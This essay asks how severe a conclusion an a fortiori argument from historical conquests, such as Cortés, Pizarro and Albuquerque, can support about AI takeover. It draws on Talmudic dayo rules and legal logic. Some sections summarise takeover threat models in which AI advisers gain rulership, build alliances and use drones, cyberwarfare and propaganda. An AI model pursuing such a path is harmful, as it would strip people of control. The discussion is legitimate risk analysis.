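# How severe a conclusion an a fortiori argument about AI risk can support

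## What is being inferred when a conquest is used as a precedent for AI takeover?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often draw comparisons with historical conquests. In 1519 about 500 Spaniards under Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico, and within two years they and their local allies had overthrown the Aztec Empire, a state of several million people. Some writers treat this as a precedent for AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power from humans against their will. They often add that the Spaniards were somewhat ahead of the Aztecs in weapons and tactics, whereas an advanced AI could be much further ahead of humanity, so humanity has even more reason to expect defeat than the Aztecs had.

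That step is an a fortiori argument (Latin for "with stronger reason"), which infers that what holds in one case holds with more reason in a case where the relevant feature is stronger. ICAR's *A FORTIORI argument*, an encyclopedia entry from a French laboratory that studies language, gives the example that a hook that can hold 20 kg can hold 10 kg. Similarly, a hook that cannot hold more than 20 kg cannot hold 30 kg. Both inferences require that the two cases can be placed on the same scale, in this example weight. Aristotle, Confucius, Muslim jurists and the rabbis of the Talmud all used the form, which the rabbis called kal va-chomer, "light and heavy".

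The hook example makes the inference look safer than it usually is, because almost nothing except weight matters in that case. Aristotle has a looser example: a man who strikes his father also strikes his neighbours, since striking a father is the rarer offence. ICAR notes that if a neighbour has been assaulted, this gives the police a reason to question the man, but not proof that he did it. Arguments from conquest are much more like this example than like the hook. They are also arguments by analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines as arguments that cite accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that a further similarity exists. In general, such arguments support their conclusions to varying degrees but never make them certain.

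### The parts of the argument

The source case, or precedent, is the known case the argument starts from, such as the conquest of Mexico. The target case is the one the conclusion is about, here a conflict between advanced AI and humanity. A strengthening difference is a difference between the two that gives more reason to expect the conclusion, for example that an AI would plan better than any sixteenth-century commander. Differences can also weaken the argument. If the Spaniards won because of something an AI would lack, the target case is weaker in that respect, and the words "with more reason" no longer apply.

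The last thing to fix is how bad the outcome is for the losing side. Four steps of severity are enough:

1. Displacement: the weaker side loses land, trade or position but still governs itself.
2. Subjugation: the weaker side survives, and the stronger side rules it.
3. Mass death: a large share of the weaker side dies.
4. Extinction: no member of the weaker group is left alive. For humanity, this means that no human is left alive.

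The scale's lower two steps concern who governs and its upper two concern who is alive, so one conquest can fall on two steps at once, as Mexico's did. An AI takeover would put humanity at subjugation at least, because humans would have lost effectively all power. The word "takeover" does not specify whether they would also lose their lives.

### Three conquests and four handicaps

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), compares conquest to AI takeover in more detail than most writing on the subject does. Its examples are three Iberian commanders who were active within about thirty years of one another.

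| Commander | His force | The other side | What he gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons at the landing | The Aztec Empire, with a capital of more than 200,000 people | Rule over the empire and, later, over his own allies |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers on arrival | The Inca Empire, much bigger than the Aztec one | Rule over the empire, complete by 1572 |
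| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | Rich and populous states around the Indian Ocean | Strategic ports, and through them control of trade |

None of the three won by marching a tiny army against a huge one. Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, as a guest, took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him. A Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him because his expedition was illegal, but he beat it by surprise and absorbed the survivors. A revolt then drove him out of the capital with heavy losses. He came back with allies from Tlaxcala and other cities that resented Aztec rule. At the final assault in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Afterwards the Spaniards broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too.

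Pizarro did something similar in Peru. He promised peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue and took the emperor captive. He later murdered the emperor and governed through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital.

Afonso matters for a different reason. His opponents had gunpowder, in several battles more of it than he did, and Portuguese ships, armour and cannon were only moderately better. Kokotajlo had not heard of Afonso before the day he began writing. He guessed from the first two cases that there would be a third like them, and went looking for it. This only partly answers the charge of picking convenient examples, since he was looking for successes. Asked later about failed conquistadors, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little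 and died of starvation or similar causes.

He concluded from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world despite four handicaps. It may have only a tiny fraction of the world's resources. Its technology and its strategic and diplomatic skill may be only a little better than its opponents'. Like Cortés, it may know very little about the place it is invading. It may also be disunited, as when Pizarro fought a civil war against fellow conquistadors in the middle of his conquest.

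He then applied each handicap to AI. On resources, he suggested picturing a fight between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, rather than between humans and robots. By the end, the advisers could have become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down the people who don't. On technology, he argued that a takeover would not require swarms of self-replicating nanobots. Better software for drones, missile defence, cyberwarfare and propaganda might be enough if the AI were about as cunning relative to its enemies as Cortés was relative to his. On knowledge, a superhuman AI would presumably learn fast, even if it began with a few general facts about its makers. And AIs could conquer the world while competing fiercely among themselves, as the Spaniards and Portuguese had conquered their parts of it while quarrelling.

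Kokotajlo's argument is mostly an analogy. He asks the reader to imagine an AI whose resources and cunning, relative to its opponents, are roughly those of Cortés. Two smaller parts of the argument are a fortiori. He expects AIs to learn and coordinate well, and he writes that if he is wrong that the conquistadors were more cunning than their enemies, the conclusion is even stronger, because they won with less of an advantage.

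### What Kokotajlo concludes, and about whom

In his view, the cases suggest only that, given mildly favourable circumstances, it "isn't as implausible that a small AI takes over the world" as people sometimes think. He adds that one set of case studies proves nothing about AI, even if it is suggestive.

Kokotajlo's modesty makes sense given the view he was attacking. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, his short talk from June 2020, describes that view as a simple model of military conflict. In that model, an AI will start in a laboratory with very little money and few other resources, so it would need something like god-like technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors are counterexamples because they conquered without ever being stronger than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's alternative model, takeover is a process of getting people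 to obey. The conqueror beats one rival, gains allies from the victory and uses them against the next rival.

This argument concerns only who wins, not what the winner does to the losers. If anything, the model assumes that most of the losers stay alive, since dead people cannot obey or serve as allies. This omission is not a flaw, because showing that a small force can win does not require saying what happens afterwards.

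Kokotajlo came close to the subject once, in the comments on his follow-up post *predictions questions about conquistadors* (2020). A commenter objected that the Spaniards did not really "conquer" the Americas, because their control stayed thin for a long time. Kokotajlo answered by listing what had happened to the people there: enslavement, the silver mines of Potosí, the destruction of temples and suppression of religions. He granted that it "wasn't complete genocide", but thought it "good enough" for an analogy with AI takeover. His concern was the period in which the weaker side can still throw the invaders out. Once that period ended, he counted the weaker side as conquered, even if the worst consequences took another century to arrive. On the scale above, that is subjugation, which he considered enough for his argument.

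### Did disease win the wars?

Soon after publication, readers disputed this account of why the conquests succeeded. Matthew Barnett argued that the main cause was smallpox and other Old World diseases, to which Native Americans had no immunity. By the time Pizarro arrived, an epidemic had killed an Inca emperor and his heir, setting off a civil war. In Mexico, smallpox broke the Aztec chain of command before the final siege. Barnett's best evidence came from Africa, where many states were no better armed than the Aztecs or the Incas but people had immunity to Old World diseases. Europeans did not conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century. On this view, the lesson for AI is about engineered pandemics and has little to do with cunning or slightly better weapons.

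The objection applies to the argument's logic as well as its history. If the Spaniards won because of a plague they carried unintentionally, being cleverer would not give an AI more of what made them win. Its advantage in planning would strengthen the argument only if planning had contributed to the Spaniards' victory.

Kokotajlo first qualified his claim with "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but maintained that it still held. The epidemics struck Cortés's native allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo calculated that even if disease had removed nine tenths of the opposition, a small force would still have beaten a region 1,000 times its size, rather than the 10,000 times he had previously claimed. Barnett objected that a society that loses nine tenths of its people also loses its ability to organise, so it can hardly fight as well as an intact society a tenth of its original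 size. They also disagreed about the death toll, and Kokotajlo came to believe that the first epidemics had killed closer to half the population.

Before reading a 1,400-page narrative history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, Kokotajlo wrote down predictions with probabilities. He gave an 80% chance that he would end up thinking Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease. He later scored this prediction as correct, putting Cortés's chances without disease at "definitely >10% and possibly >50%". Cortés had ruled Mexico through the captive emperor for several months before smallpox arrived, and the revolt that ended this first period of rule began after Spaniards massacred nobles at a festival while Cortés was away. Kokotajlo scored another prediction, that disease had helped the Spaniards keep control later, as between ambiguous and wrong. After reading three long books,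 he withdrew the caveat and declared his original claims correct.

That seems too strong. The months of rule before the epidemic are good evidence that Cortés could get very far without it. But he lost the city, and the campaign that won it back came after smallpox had spread. A chance that may be anywhere from 10% to above 50% is compatible with disease having decided the outcome. It is also one reader's estimate, and it relies on a nineteenth-century narrative that a commenter criticised as a poor guide, recommending modern historians such as Matthew Restall instead. The estimate does support the weaker claim Kokotajlo mostly needs, that such conquests are *occasionally* possible.

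Afonso's victories are the clearest evidence against the disease theory, since neither plague nor civil war helped him. However, he took ports and did not try to overthrow the empires behind them, most of which went on governing themselves after losing a share of their trade. The precedent that did not depend on disease therefore had the mildest outcome, closer to displacement than to anything more severe, at least outside the captured cities. Anyone who uses Afonso to show that skill and technology suffice for victory has to accept a less severe conclusion.

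A second dispute is over how large the Spanish advantage was. Kokotajlo needs it to be small, because conquests won with an overwhelming lead would be little evidence against the view that only such a lead will do. One questioner at the talk suggested that armour impervious to Aztec weapons amounts to a god-like power, and another commenter cited a military historian who placed American armies thousands of years behind those of the Old World. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that they were nearly annihilated several times. Elsewhere he conceded that the advantage was very large judging by results, and explained that he had meant how it would have looked on paper to someone who did not know the outcome. That clarification is reasonable, but the precedent then shows that observers underestimate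 what a moderate-looking lead can do, not that a moderate lead is enough.

### The larger gap

Kokotajlo mostly argued from an equal gap, but the economist James Miller argued from a bigger one in a January 2026 essay of historical analogies. Miller lists thirteen ways artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could go wrong, and pairs each with cases in which a similar pattern has already done serious harm. The conquests appear in the first group, on imbalances of power. Miller says Cortés redirected a whole civilisation with only modest advantages in information, coordination and willingness to use violence. He argues that there would be a "far larger gap" between a superintelligence and humans in foresight and the ability to model the world, so a superintelligence could also prevail from a small base.

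Here the a fortiori argument is fully explicit. Miller reasons from the conquest of Mexico to a takeover by superintelligence, and the larger gap in power strengthens the inference. From Cortés he concludes that a superintelligence could steer human institutions in whatever direction its objectives require, which is no more terrible than the precedent. He draws similar conclusions from other conquests. From Pizarro he infers that a system need only capture a few critical levers of power, after which society's own machinery serves the invader. He uses the Normans in England to show that a small group can gain durable control over a larger and older society. British settlement in Australia is the harshest of his colonial cases in this group, and he mentions the devastation of the Aboriginal population, but the parallel he draws is that human interests would become politically irrelevant. All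 of these outcomes are forms of subjugation, so the larger gap makes a takeover more believable without making the inferred outcome more severe than the precedent.

Miller thinks extinction is possible, but he takes his precedents for it from outside human conquest. Alongside the conquests, he mentions rats and snakes that reached islands and wiped out native species. Later he describes the Great Oxygenation Event, when early photosynthesising bacteria filled the environment with oxygen that was poisonous to most existing life, as an extinction-level precedent. He therefore supports the more severe conclusion with more severe cases. Whether bacteria and island rats are good models for AI is debatable, but this approach is more careful than starting from the conquest of Mexico and inferring a worse outcome than the one that occurred there.

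So far, the size of the advantage has been used only to infer whether the stronger side wins, and how severe the outcome would be is a separate question. Similarly, a hook that gives way under 20 kg will give way under 30 kg, but this doesn't show whether it will bend or snap. Some readers may understandably infer severity anyway, because if a slightly stronger invader reduced an empire to servitude, it feels as though an enormously stronger one should do something enormously worse.

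Results also may not keep growing with the advantage. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, a commenter proposed that once an advantage crosses some threshold, how much a conqueror takes may depend more on how much there is to take than on the size of the advantage. The commenter drew a comparison with the richest people in the world, who are not a million times cleverer or harder-working than the average person. Kokotajlo agreed. The comment was about the extent of conquest, not the fate of the conquered, but it gives a reason to be wary of inferring the size of an outcome from the size of an advantage.

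If Cortés subjugated Mexico with a small advantage, does a much larger advantage show that AI would subjugate humanity, or that it would exterminate it? The rabbis of the Talmud faced a version of this difficulty in law, and their rule of dayo ("it is enough") makes the conclusion of an a fortiori argument no more severe than the case it is drawn from.

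## What does the Talmudic rule of dayo limit, and why?

The rabbis of the Talmud found the rule in Numbers 12, where Miriam speaks against her brother Moses and God strikes her with a skin disease. When Moses prays for her, God answers that she would hide in shame for seven days if her father had spat in her face, so she must stay outside the camp for seven days. The rabbis read this answer as a kal va-chomer, in a passage that Hadran's *Bava Kamma 25* gives in Hebrew and English. God's rebuke is graver than a father's, so it ought to bring fourteen days of shame instead of seven, but dayo kept Miriam's sentence at seven.

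The a fortiori inference by itself gives only a lower bound. As My Jewish Learning's *Bava Kamma 25* explains, if shaming by a parent brings seven days, shaming by God cannot bring fewer, but nothing proves that it brings more. Dayo sets the punishment at that lower bound, seven days.

### Why fourteen days?

Even the seven days needed explaining, since no law in the Torah (the five books of Moses) sets a penalty for angering one's father. In *Insights Into The Daily Daf*, Kornfeld reports two medieval suggestions: the seven days are modeled on the week of mourning, or they recall an occasion when Miriam's father rebuked her.

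The fourteen days puzzled commentators more. A graver rebuke should bring a longer exile, but they asked why it was not eight days, or forever. *Zevahim 69a-b* (2018), a short commentary on another passage that uses the rule, collects three replies. Rabbeinu Tam, a twelfth-century French scholar, held that every person has three makers, a mother, a father and God, and that God counts for as much as both parents together, so an offence against him deserves double. Rabbeinu Hayyim HaCohen thought that Miriam deserved only slightly more than seven days, but quarantine for her disease came in whole weeks, so the next possible term was fourteen. Nahmanides, in the thirteenth century, thought the number needed no explanation, because "twice as much" is how such texts express "more".

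Ohr Somayach's *Zevachim 65* gives a different version of Rabbeinu Hayyim's reply, in which Miriam deserved to stay outside forever and two weeks was the longest quarantine that the Torah prescribes. The two versions rest on opposite assumptions about how much more she deserved, but both arrive at fourteen days because the number comes from the quarantine rules in both. Rabbeinu Tam takes it from a theory of how children come to exist. No one derives it from the fact alone that God is greater than a father. Arguments from Cortés to AI have the same gap, so anyone who names a particular worse outcome must have another reason for choosing it.

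### The goring ox

God sentenced Miriam, but the Mishnah, the collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE on which the rest of the Talmud comments, applies dayo to a case that a human court would have to decide. An ox gores another animal on the land of that animal's owner. Rabbi Tarfon, who taught in the late first and early second centuries, said the ox's owner owes full damages. His colleagues, the Sages, said he owes half. *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 2 Mishnah 5* contains their debate, with a fifteenth-century commentary by Bartenura.

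Both sides took their starting points from the Torah. They classed the damage an ox can do as "tooth" (eating), "foot" (trampling) or "horn" (goring and similar attacks, such as pushing, biting and kicking). The owner of an ox with no record of attacks owes the following.

| Type of damage | In a public place | On the injured party's land |
|---|---|---|
| Tooth and foot (eating, trampling) | Nothing | Full damages |
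| Horn (goring and other attacks) | Half damages | Rabbi Tarfon: full. The Sages: half |

Rabbi Tarfon first argued from eating and trampling, for which an animal's owner pays nothing in a public place but full damages on the injured party's land. Since the law is stricter on the injured party's land, he reasoned, and goring already costs the owner half damages in a public place, it should cost full damages on the injured party's land. The Sages answered that it is enough for the conclusion to be like its source. Because the owner pays half damages for goring in a public place, he pays half on the injured party's land too.

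This first argument does show that the owner owes at least half. To reach full damages, Rabbi Tarfon must also assume that the payment rises with the strictness of the place. That is a proportionality premise, a premise that the outcome grows with the relevant feature. In *Logic in the Talmud*, the logician Avi Sion (2018) calls an a fortiori argument that uses one "a crescendo". He points out that Rabbi Tarfon applied the premise with restraint. Going from nothing to full damages is a rise of 100 percentage points, and the same rise from half would give 150%. Neither side considered that figure, because the Torah's laws of damage use only nothing, half and full.

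Rabbi Tarfon then rearranged the same three facts into a better argument. In a public place, the owner pays half damages for goring and nothing for trampling, so the law is stricter about goring. On the injured party's land, the owner pays full damages for trampling, so he must pay at least as much for goring. This time the source case already carries full damages, so the conclusion does not go beyond it and Rabbi Tarfon needs no proportionality premise. This seems to satisfy dayo completely.

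The Sages nevertheless repeated their answer word for word: half damages in a public place, so half damages on the injured party's land. Sion considers whether they misheard Rabbi Tarfon or a copyist repeated a line, but decides that they meant what they said. The traditional explanation, from the eleventh-century French commentator Rashi, is that Rabbi Tarfon could show that goring is the stricter category only by citing the half damages for goring in a public place. That case is still part of his argument, even though he no longer treats it as the source, so it still limits what he can conclude about goring.

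In *Shemini (5765)*, an essay on the logic of the passage, Rabbi Michael Avraham finds this hard to defend. If dayo means that the argument proves no more than the source case carries, it is unclear why the conclusion should drop to half damages, since the source case here carries full damages. One defence he considers is that the Sages might say goring is stricter than trampling only up to half damages. He finds this too convenient, because a similar reservation would rescue any a fortiori argument from any counterexample.

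His other defence separates whether the owner is liable from how much he owes. The law is stricter on goring than on trampling when it comes to liability, since the owner pays for goring even in a public place. It isn't clearly stricter on the amount, because he pays only half there, whereas owners who pay for trampling pay in full. The comparison with trampling therefore proves that the owner is liable for goring on the injured party's land, but the amount has to come from the law of goring. This is the more promising defence, and it closely resembles the distinction between whether an AI would win a conflict and what would then happen to the losers.

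An argument about AI can take the shape of Rabbi Tarfon's second attempt. Rats needed no cunning to wipe out native species on islands. The conquest of Mexico suggests that cunning makes an invader more dangerous. A cunning invader should therefore do at least as much harm as the rats did, if its victims were equally defenceless. This conclusion doesn't go beyond its source, which is already an extinction. A follower of the Sages would reply that the only cunning invaders in the argument, the Spanish, subjugated their victims, so the argument supports no more than subjugation. Whether that reply succeeds depends on the purpose of dayo, because a court may have a reason to prefer the milder result that doesn't apply to a forecaster.

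### When did Rabbi Tarfon accept dayo?

Later rabbis, whose discussions of the Mishnah make up the Gemara, were surprised that Rabbi Tarfon resisted dayo at all, because they had found the rule in the story of Miriam and so considered it a rule of the Torah. They concluded that he accepted dayo except where it would make the kal va-chomer add nothing. Hadran's text gives their explanation in full.

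On this reading, Rabbi Tarfon thought that the Torah itself set no term for a divine rebuke. The inference produced fourteen days and dayo removed seven, which left seven days that the inference had established. With the ox, the Torah had already set half damages for goring, and the inference added another half. Dayo would have removed everything the inference added, so Rabbi Tarfon did not apply it. Avraham cites Rashi's explanation that the biblical law of half damages covers the injured party's land as well as public places, so the court would have known to award half damages without any inference.

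The Sages could reply that Miriam's case was the same. God's command to shut her out for seven days already set the term, so the inference could have added only a second week, and dayo cancelled all of it. Rabbi Tarfon needed that command as evidence that dayo exists, so for him it could not also set the term. The Sages then pointed to the next verse, which reports that Miriam was outside the camp for seven days. Rabbi Tarfon took this second mention to show that dayo applies generally, and that God had not made an exception out of respect for Moses.

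Avraham objects that redundancy is a strange reason to set dayo aside. If an inference adds nothing to a verse, a court can ignore it and need not double the damages to make the inference useful. He suggests that Rabbi Tarfon had a stronger complaint. If goring costs only half on the injured party's land, where trampling costs full damages, then goring is not the stricter category. Applying dayo to the second argument destroys the ranking on which that argument relied. The Sages therefore have to accept that the law is stricter about goring in one place and more lenient in another. This is awkward but not contradictory, and according to Bartenura the law follows the Sages.

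No one in this discussion rejects dayo outright. The rabbis of the Gemara looked for an earlier teacher who did, considered two rulings about ritual impurity, and found another explanation for each.

A separate source can, however, override dayo, as in a dispute about inheritance whose text is on Sefaria. A daughter inherits from her mother. A son has a stronger claim than a daughter to their father's estate, so by kal va-chomer he must inherit from their mother too. The dispute was over whether he also comes before his sister, as he does with their father's estate. Rabbi Zekharya ben Hakatzav said that he does not, because his right to his mother's property was inferred from the daughter's, and it is enough for his right to equal hers. His opponents accepted dayo in general, but they put the son first on the basis of a separate verse about inheritance, which they read as treating the mother's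 side like the father's. The leading authorities sided with them.

Someone who argues that AI would exterminate humanity can make a similar reply. Even if dayo prevents the conquest of Mexico from counting as evidence for an outcome worse than the conquest, it still allows other evidence for that outcome.

### What the rule protects against

Sion considers dayo a moral rule more than a logical one. When the same facts support two equally good arguments, judges should adopt the one with the less severe result, because their reasoning may be wrong and someone else would suffer for the mistake. In the ox case, the Torah sets half damages for goring. Rabbi Tarfon would add the other half by inferring it from the Torah's other amounts, but that inference is a judge's own and could be wrong. Under the Sages' rule, a judge can use such reasoning to extend a known penalty to a new case but not to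 increase it.

Avraham's account is closer to a rule of evidence. A kal va-chomer shows that the new case is at least as strict as the old one, and since nothing proves that it is stricter, the court takes the minimum. Both accounts give the same result for Miriam and for Rabbi Tarfon's first argument. His second argument for full damages did not exceed its source, yet the Sages still refused. A lack of proof does not explain that refusal very well, as Avraham recognises. Reluctance to let judges raise payments by their own reasoning explains it better.

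The inheritance case fits the moral account less well, since no one in it has done anything wrong. But putting the son first would deprive his sister of her share, and without the separate verse the court would have imposed that loss by inference alone. In all these cases dayo limits what authorities may do to people. It is a separate question whether dayo is also a law of logic, which would make it apply to predictions of fact.

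### Why courts do not punish by inference

Dayo lets a court apply the penalty for a lighter case to a graver one, but not increase it. A related rule, ein onshin min ha-din ("one does not punish from an inference"), forbids carrying the penalty over at all. Avraham notes that the Talmud records a dispute over whether this rule is correct, but it became a standard principle.

The rule against punishing by inference comes from a law about incest, which the rabbis discuss in Hadran's *Makkot 5*. Leviticus sets a penalty for a man who sleeps with his father's daughter or his mother's daughter. A full sister is both, so the a fortiori argument for punishing him in her case too could hardly be stronger. Yet the verse adds a phrase about "his sister", which the rabbis took to cover full sisters. They reasoned that the Torah would not have needed the phrase if courts could punish by inference.

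The same discussion applies the rule to false witnesses. Under biblical law, witnesses who plot to have an innocent man executed suffer the death they planned for him. The court puts them to death if other witnesses expose the plot after the verdict but before the execution. One rabbi taught that the court does not put them to death if the execution has already taken place. His father objected that if they die for failing to kill the man, they should surely die for succeeding. The son replied that his father had himself taught that courts do not punish by inference. The rabbis then extended a rule to lashes and exile, but Dafyomi.co.il's *Admitting That One Is "Chayav Misah"* shows that commentators disagree about whether they meant the rule against punishing by inference or a different one about false witnesses.

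Two cases look like exceptions. God seems to have punished Miriam by kal va-chomer, but Avraham replies in *Q&A*, an exchange with a reader, that God punished her because he judged it right, and used the inference only to explain the sentence to humans. In the debate about the ox, both sides reasoned by kal va-chomer about what its owner owed. Taragin, in *Can a Kal ve-Chomer be Employed to Administer Monetary Compensation*, suggests that damages may be compensation rather than punishment, or that the rule may exist because judges make mistakes, and a court can correct a mistaken payment but not a mistaken execution. The Mekhilta, an early rabbinic commentary on Exodus, however, applies the rule to damages too.

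Commentators also disagreed about the reason for the rule. Taragin reads Rashi as holding that kal va-chomer lacks the necessary authority because it is a person's own reasoning and not part of the tradition the rabbis received. Others feared that the lighter and graver cases might differ in a way no one had noticed. Both explanations concern the weakness of the judge's position and support the caution that dayo requires.

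The Maharsha, a Polish commentator who died in 1631, gave a different kind of reason, which Weinbach (2010) summarises in *Sanhedrin 51*. Execution by a court atones for the sinner, and the penalty matches the gravity of the crime. A penalty that atones for a lighter crime may not be enough for a graver one, so the court cannot assume that the same penalty is right for both.

Avraham's *Included in Two Hundred Is a Maneh* collects cases that later scholars explained in a similar way. In the case of the false witnesses, the court does not execute them once their victim is dead. According to the Kesef Mishneh, a sixteenth-century commentary, their sin is then too great for them to receive the atonement that execution would bring, so the court leaves them to be judged after death. The law also punishes a man who gives some of his children to the idol Molech, but not one who gives all of them.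 The rabbis based this on the wording of a verse, and a medieval code explains it by saying that God does not want so great a sinner to have atonement.

In both cases the human court imposes no penalty for the graver offence, and the scholars expect a worse punishment from heaven. This reasoning doesn't support a ceiling at the level of the source case. It doesn't support a proportionality premise either, because the response differs in kind from the lighter offence's penalty and is not simply a larger amount of it.

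Avraham thinks the problem can arise even when the graver act literally includes the lighter one. He describes a Belgian law that forbade the sale of two litres of wine at a time. A judge allowed a customer to buy ten litres, although ten litres include two, because the law was meant to stop workers from spending their week's wages in the pub. In his other example, an Israeli court held that a disciplinary tribunal's power to remove a judge permanently did not imply a power to suspend her. Suspension is a temporary punishment for someone who is still fit to be a judge, whereas permanent removal is a finding that she is unfit, so suspension is not a smaller amount of removal. Avraham thinks the severity of a punishment does not follow from the severity of the offence at all.

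The steps from displacement to extinction can mislead in the same way. Extinction is worse for the victims than subjugation, but it is not just a more extreme form of subjugation, because a conqueror who wants labour or tribute needs living subjects. If a much larger advantage meant the stronger side no longer wanted anything from the weaker one, the outcome might differ in kind from the conquest of Mexico, and could be milder or worse.

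## What can a stronger case prove by logic alone?

Whatever reasons the rabbis had for dayo, some of the conclusions it blocks would not follow anyway. Writing the argument out in full makes it easier to see which ones. Sion (2018), in *Exposing Fake Logic*, does this with four terms:

- P is more R than Q is.
- Q is R enough to be S.
- Therefore, P is R enough to be S.

In his example, Jack (P) can run faster (R) than Jill (Q), so if Jill is fast enough to cover a mile in under 15 minutes (S), Jack is too. In the argument from Mexico, P is an advanced AI in a conflict with humanity, Q is Cortés in his conflict with the Aztecs, R is the advantage over the opponent, and S is winning.

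The proof depends on the word "enough". It means that there is a minimum amount of R for being S, and that whatever has at least that amount is S. To cover a mile in under 15 minutes, a runner needs a speed of just over 4 miles an hour. If Jill runs at 5 miles an hour and Jack at 6, Jill is above the minimum and Jack is further above it. In general, let Rp and Rq be the amounts of R that P and Q have, and let Rs be the minimum for being S:

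1. Rp > Rq, because P is more R than Q.
2. Rq ≥ Rs, because Q is R enough to be S.
3. Therefore, Rp > Rs.
4. Whatever has at least Rs is S, so P is S.

The proof works even if nobody knows the minimum that would be enough. In *Arguing a fortiori*, d'Almeida (2017) illustrates this with an English case from 1900 about a document that listed livestock as "2 horses, 4 cows". An earlier court had found "21 milch cows" too vague, so "4 cows" was too vague as well. Descriptions of horses needed more detail than descriptions of cows, so "2 horses" also failed. The judges didn't have to decide how much detail would have been enough. Similarly, Kokotajlo doesn't need to know the smallest advantage that would let a few hundred men overthrow an empire, as long as Cortés had at least that much.

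R has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. Sion (2013), in *A Fortiori Logic*, points out that humans are more intelligent than horses but can't outrun them. The word "advantage" can easily hide a change in meaning, for example from the Spaniards' immunity to smallpox to an AI's skill in planning.

R also has to be sufficient by itself. Sion imagines a club that admits people by age and income, so a man who is old enough to join can still be refused because he isn't rich enough. A commander as clever as Cortés but without ships, soldiers or allies would not have conquered Mexico, and cleverness alone might not be enough for an AI either.

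People usually leave most of these premises out. d'Almeida gives the example "He does not touch cider; he will certainly refuse whisky." The inference works if the man refuses cider because it contains too much alcohol for him. If he refuses it because he dislikes drinks made from fruit, he may like whisky. This helps resolve a disagreement over whether a fortiori arguments are logically valid. D'Almeida holds that they are, whereas *LFE #3*, a lesson in legal theory, denies it on the ground that true premises do not guarantee a true conclusion. The remark about cider does not guarantee the conclusion about whisky by itself, but the conclusion follows once the speaker adds that the man refuses every drink above a certain strength.

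For arguments about AI, the difficulty is then in justifying the added premise, which would have to state that some level of advantage always brings victory. No one has shown that, and luck and circumstances mattered too much in the conquests for them to establish it. So even the conclusion that an AI would win is only probable, and the formal proof is best seen as the upper limit of what such an argument could achieve.

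### When two cases differ in several ways

Jack and Jill differ only in speed, but an AI would differ from Cortés in many ways, some of which would be disadvantages. Researchers who study reasoning from legal precedents have a strict rule for this situation, which Van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, calls the result model. If a court decided for one party, it must decide the same way in any new case at least as favourable to that party. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) states that every difference between the two cases must leave the new one at least as strong for the same outcome. If even one difference favours the other party, the precedent no longer requires the same decision.

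By that standard, the conquest of Mexico does not prove anything about AI. An AI might plan better, learn faster and coordinate better than the Spaniards did, but it would start out on computers that belong to its opponents, and it would not arrive with an epidemic to which it alone was immune unless it made one. The European failures in most of Africa before the late nineteenth century don't prove that an AI would fail, since it might be much better at planning than those Europeans. Both precedents can still be evidence, but anyone who uses them has to weigh the differences against each other, and the a fortiori form does not help with that.

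Precedents can also be inconsistent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* describes a court that decides for the plaintiff, and then for the defendant in a case where the plaintiff's position is stronger. A later case may fall under both decisions, and its facts alone do not settle which one to follow. History has similar cases. The Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés was twice the size of his own, but it lost. Anyone who ranked the two forces by numbers and equipment would have expected the larger one to do at least as well as his. The natural explanation is that surprise, or something else missing from the ranking, mattered more.

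In the result model, a court decides only which party wins. Even a precedent that fully met the model's condition would not determine how much the loser has to pay.

### Why a worse outcome does not follow

Suppose someone argues that Jill can run a mile in under 15 minutes and Jack is faster, so Jack can run one in under 5. This doesn't follow, because Jack could be faster than Jill and still need 10 minutes. The conclusion contains something that was not in the premises, which Sion describes as a fifth term. The premise has one outcome, S1 (a mile in under 15 minutes), and the conclusion has a greater one, S2 (a mile in under 5). Each has its own minimum speed. The premises establish that P, here Jack, is above the minimum for S1, but he could be above or below the higher minimum for S2.

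A second gap matters more for AI. If the premises are true, a certain amount of R is sufficient for S1, but it does not follow that some amount is sufficient for S2. Let S1 be subjugation and S2 extinction. At best, the conquest of Mexico shows that Cortés had enough of an advantage to subjugate the Aztecs. It does not show how much more he would have needed to exterminate them, or that a large enough advantage always leads to extermination.

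Comparing what the two outcomes require cannot fully close the first gap, because it shows at most that an AI could exterminate humanity. Sion has a form of the argument for such comparisons, in which lifting 50 kilos takes more strength than lifting 30, so anyone who can lift 50 can lift 30. Similarly, if exterminating people takes a larger advantage than ruling them, an AI that could exterminate humanity could also rule it. But someone who starts from Mexico needs to infer extinction from subjugation. If ruling people is sometimes harder than killing them, that inference can work, but it establishes only the ability to exterminate. D'Almeida criticises Sion's use of "enough" because a person can be tall enough to be a basketball player and yet not be one. In the same way, a conqueror can be strong enough to kill everyone and not do it.

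In a 1983 English case, a widow tried to get a larger S. She argued that a provision of £259,000 was too little from an estate of about £1.5 million. Her lawyer said that £350,000 would have been appropriate if she and her husband had divorced. Since a wife who had behaved impeccably in a happy marriage should not do worse than a divorced one, he concluded "by a fortiori reasoning" that she should get £450,000. The judge who gave the main judgment did not accept that she must be entitled to more than on divorce, and remarked that the extra £100,000 was perhaps rather arbitrary. D'Almeida thinks he was right. Her argument could support the same amount as in a divorce, but not the extra £100,000, just as the argument about Miriam could not support a second week outside the camp. The widow might still have deserved the extra sum, but she would have needed a separate argument for it.

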